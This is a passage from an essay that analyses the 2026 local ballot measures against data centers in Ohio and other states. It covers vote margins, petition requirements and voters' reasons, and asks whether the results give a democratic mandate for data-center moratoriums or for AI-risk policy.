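The measures also varied in legal force. As of late September, Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, had counted 38 measures for all of 2026. Nine were advisory, and the other 29 would make or reject laws, zoning decisions or agreements. In Joliet, Illinois, voters rejected an advisory question about permitting new data centers. The city council may still permit one, but it can no longer say that residents want it. In Wilmington, Ohio, by contrast, voters rejected four rezonings, so the land for a proposed $6 billion data center stays residential.

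Voters opposed data centers by large margins. About 82 percent of voters in Alhambra, California, supported a ban, as did about 77 percent in Edgewater, Florida. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports margins above 70 percent in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton, all in Ohio. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters opposed data center development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

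In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center that could use up to 1.4 gigawatts, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Like any vote on a person, the recall could have reflected other complaints about the mayor. But Piqua's voters also approved a ban on the same day, so there is little doubt about what most of them wanted.

### Who put the measures on the ballot

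Of the 38 measures Byrne counted, 31 qualified through citizens' petitions and local governments referred the other seven. In Port Washington, a group called Great Lakes Neighbors United collected about 1,000 signatures, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Conserve Ohio, which describes itself as a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported campaigns to amend the charters of ten cities and villages, and all ten succeeded.

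Getting a measure on the ballot can be hard, so the measures that qualified reflect local law and paperwork as well as how strongly residents felt. In Wilmington, petitioners needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition because it left out legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters had no right to a referendum on the tax incentives for a data center.

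Statewide campaigns are harder still. Campaigners in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures by July 2026 for a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts, and they now hope to bring an amendment to voters in 2027. Ohio sets the requirement at 10 percent of the votes cast for governor, so it rose after the same November election that produced so many local victories. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that record turnout has made the task more difficult. If 5 million people voted for governor, for example, the campaign would need 500,000 signatures.

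### Why people voted against data centers

The reasons people gave were mostly local. Trapnell mentions water and electricity use, the land data centers cover, noise from cooling systems and pressure on utilities. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and how fast companies are building.

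When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents in their national sample to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned harm to the environment and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life. Some of the remaining answers may have been about AI, jobs or human extinction. But to attribute the November results to fear of superintelligence, campaigners would need a survey showing that such fear was common among voters in these towns, and nobody seems to have conducted one.

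Suppose a data center made no noise, supplied its own power and water, paid generous taxes, and was built only to train a superintelligence. Nearly all of the reasons voters gave would no longer apply, but a campaigner like those in PauseAI would still consider it just as dangerous. If the data center instead was loud, used a lot of water, and only stored family photographs, most of the voters' reasons would still apply but the campaigner's would not.

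### What the measures authorize

The binding measures authorize local limits on building. In Alhambra and Edgewater, more than three quarters of voters chose a specific ban, and the measures covered nothing else. A city council that enforces the ban therefore has a very clear mandate. The advisory votes give councils strong evidence of what residents want, and a council that ignores them should have to explain why.

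These measures carry authority only in the places that passed them. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and roughly one in 1,000 of them voted on such a measure in November. Jessica Baker, a co-founder of Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock that the results showed the state that "the majority of the people do not want this". She is probably right about Ohio, because Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. But the poll, not the local votes, supports her claim about the whole state, because campaigners chose where to hold the votes and presumably chose places where they expected to win.

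These votes only partly support a national moratorium on data centers, such as the one Sanders proposed in March. Many opponents wanted their own community to decide. A federal moratorium would overrule Harwood, which declined to add even an extra review, and any town that wants the tax revenue. Someone who voted for local control could consistently object both to Congress forcing a data center on her town and to Congress stopping every data center.

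The measures authorize nothing about AI risk. None of the reported texts mentions superintelligence, model testing or limits on training computation. After a ban in Piqua, Meta may move its computers to another county, where it could train the same model. Casar called the revolt against data centers "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", which is a prediction about what voters will want later. Sanders can cite the results as a sign that people will stand up to technology companies, and this may well encourage other members of Congress, but he would need a vote on banning superintelligence to have authority for a ban.

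If Grossback, Peterson and Stimson are right, the election may affect AI policy anyway. Republicans who read it as a revolt against AI in general could vote for AI bills in the first months of 2027 that they would normally oppose. Those bills would become law partly because of a misunderstanding, and support for them might fade as members of Congress look at the polls again.

### Whether a binding vote solves the intensity problem

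Supporters of direct democracy can argue that a binding vote deals with intensity better than anything politicians do. Campaigners may spend every weekend collecting signatures, but each has only one vote on election day, so they have to persuade neighbors who care less. A senator who decides on the basis of letters has to guess what the silent majority thinks, whereas a referendum counts everyone in that majority who votes.

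This is a strong argument against rule by a loud minority, but it does not address the opposite danger, that a majority with little at stake will defeat a minority with a great deal at stake, as in the hypothetical town at the beginning. A binding vote produces that result. Local votes reduce the problem somewhat, because people who live near a data center usually have more at stake than people in the next state. But local boundaries only roughly match who is affected. Residents of a neighboring town may share the same power grid and have no vote, and neither does a patient in another state who would benefit from the computing power.

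Critics also point out that people who feel strongly about an issue are more likely to vote. Suppose that 40 of a town's 100 adults want a ban and 60 do not. In a quiet spring election, 60 percent of those who want the ban and 30 percent of those who don't might vote, and the ban would pass by 24 to 18. In November, with races for governor and senator on the same ballot, turnout in the two groups might be 65 and 55 percent, and the ban would fail by 33 to 26.

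Turnout cannot easily explain the results of November 2026, though. If supporters and opponents of data centers had been equally numerous, a vote of 77 percent against them would have required opponents to turn out at

77/23 ≈ 3.3 times

the rate of supporters. If 80 percent of opponents had voted, only 24 percent of supporters could have. That is hardly believable in an election with record turnout in Ohio, where half of the measures were. The result also matches NBC's exit poll, in which 76 percent of voters nationally said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The spring votes deserve more caution, since only about 4,100 people voted on the measure in Port Washington.

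Control over the question is a more serious problem. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that whoever writes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can often get more than the typical voter wants. Suppose that a company plans a 1,000-megawatt data center, that the typical resident would accept one of up to 100 megawatts, and that petitioners propose a total ban. The resident must choose between no data center, which is 100 megawatts below her maximum, and the company's plan, which is 900 above it. She votes for the ban, and it passes although most of the town would have preferred a limit.

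The 86 percent of voters who banned data centers in Monterey Park, California, in June (*June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026) may have faced a choice of this kind. They also heard mostly one side. Governing reports that the measure had no formal opposition, because the developer had withdrawn in March and said it would stay out of the campaign. Amy Wong, a co-founder of a local group that supported the ban, welcomed that "future city councils cannot overturn" it. That protects residents from a council that developers have helped to elect. It also means that if residents change their minds, because a quieter design appears or the city runs short of money, they will need another referendum to lift the ban.

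Councils can reduce the petitioners' control by putting a moderate option next to the ban, so that voters can choose between a ban, a size limit and no new rule. A state could do the same in a vote on superintelligence. The United States has no national referendum, but many states let citizens put laws on the ballot, and a legislature can often submit an advisory question. If voters could choose between a ban, mandatory safety standards and neither, and both sides had months to explain the drawbacks, the winning side would have a democratic mandate, which no campaign on AI risk has had so far. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that the ban might not win.
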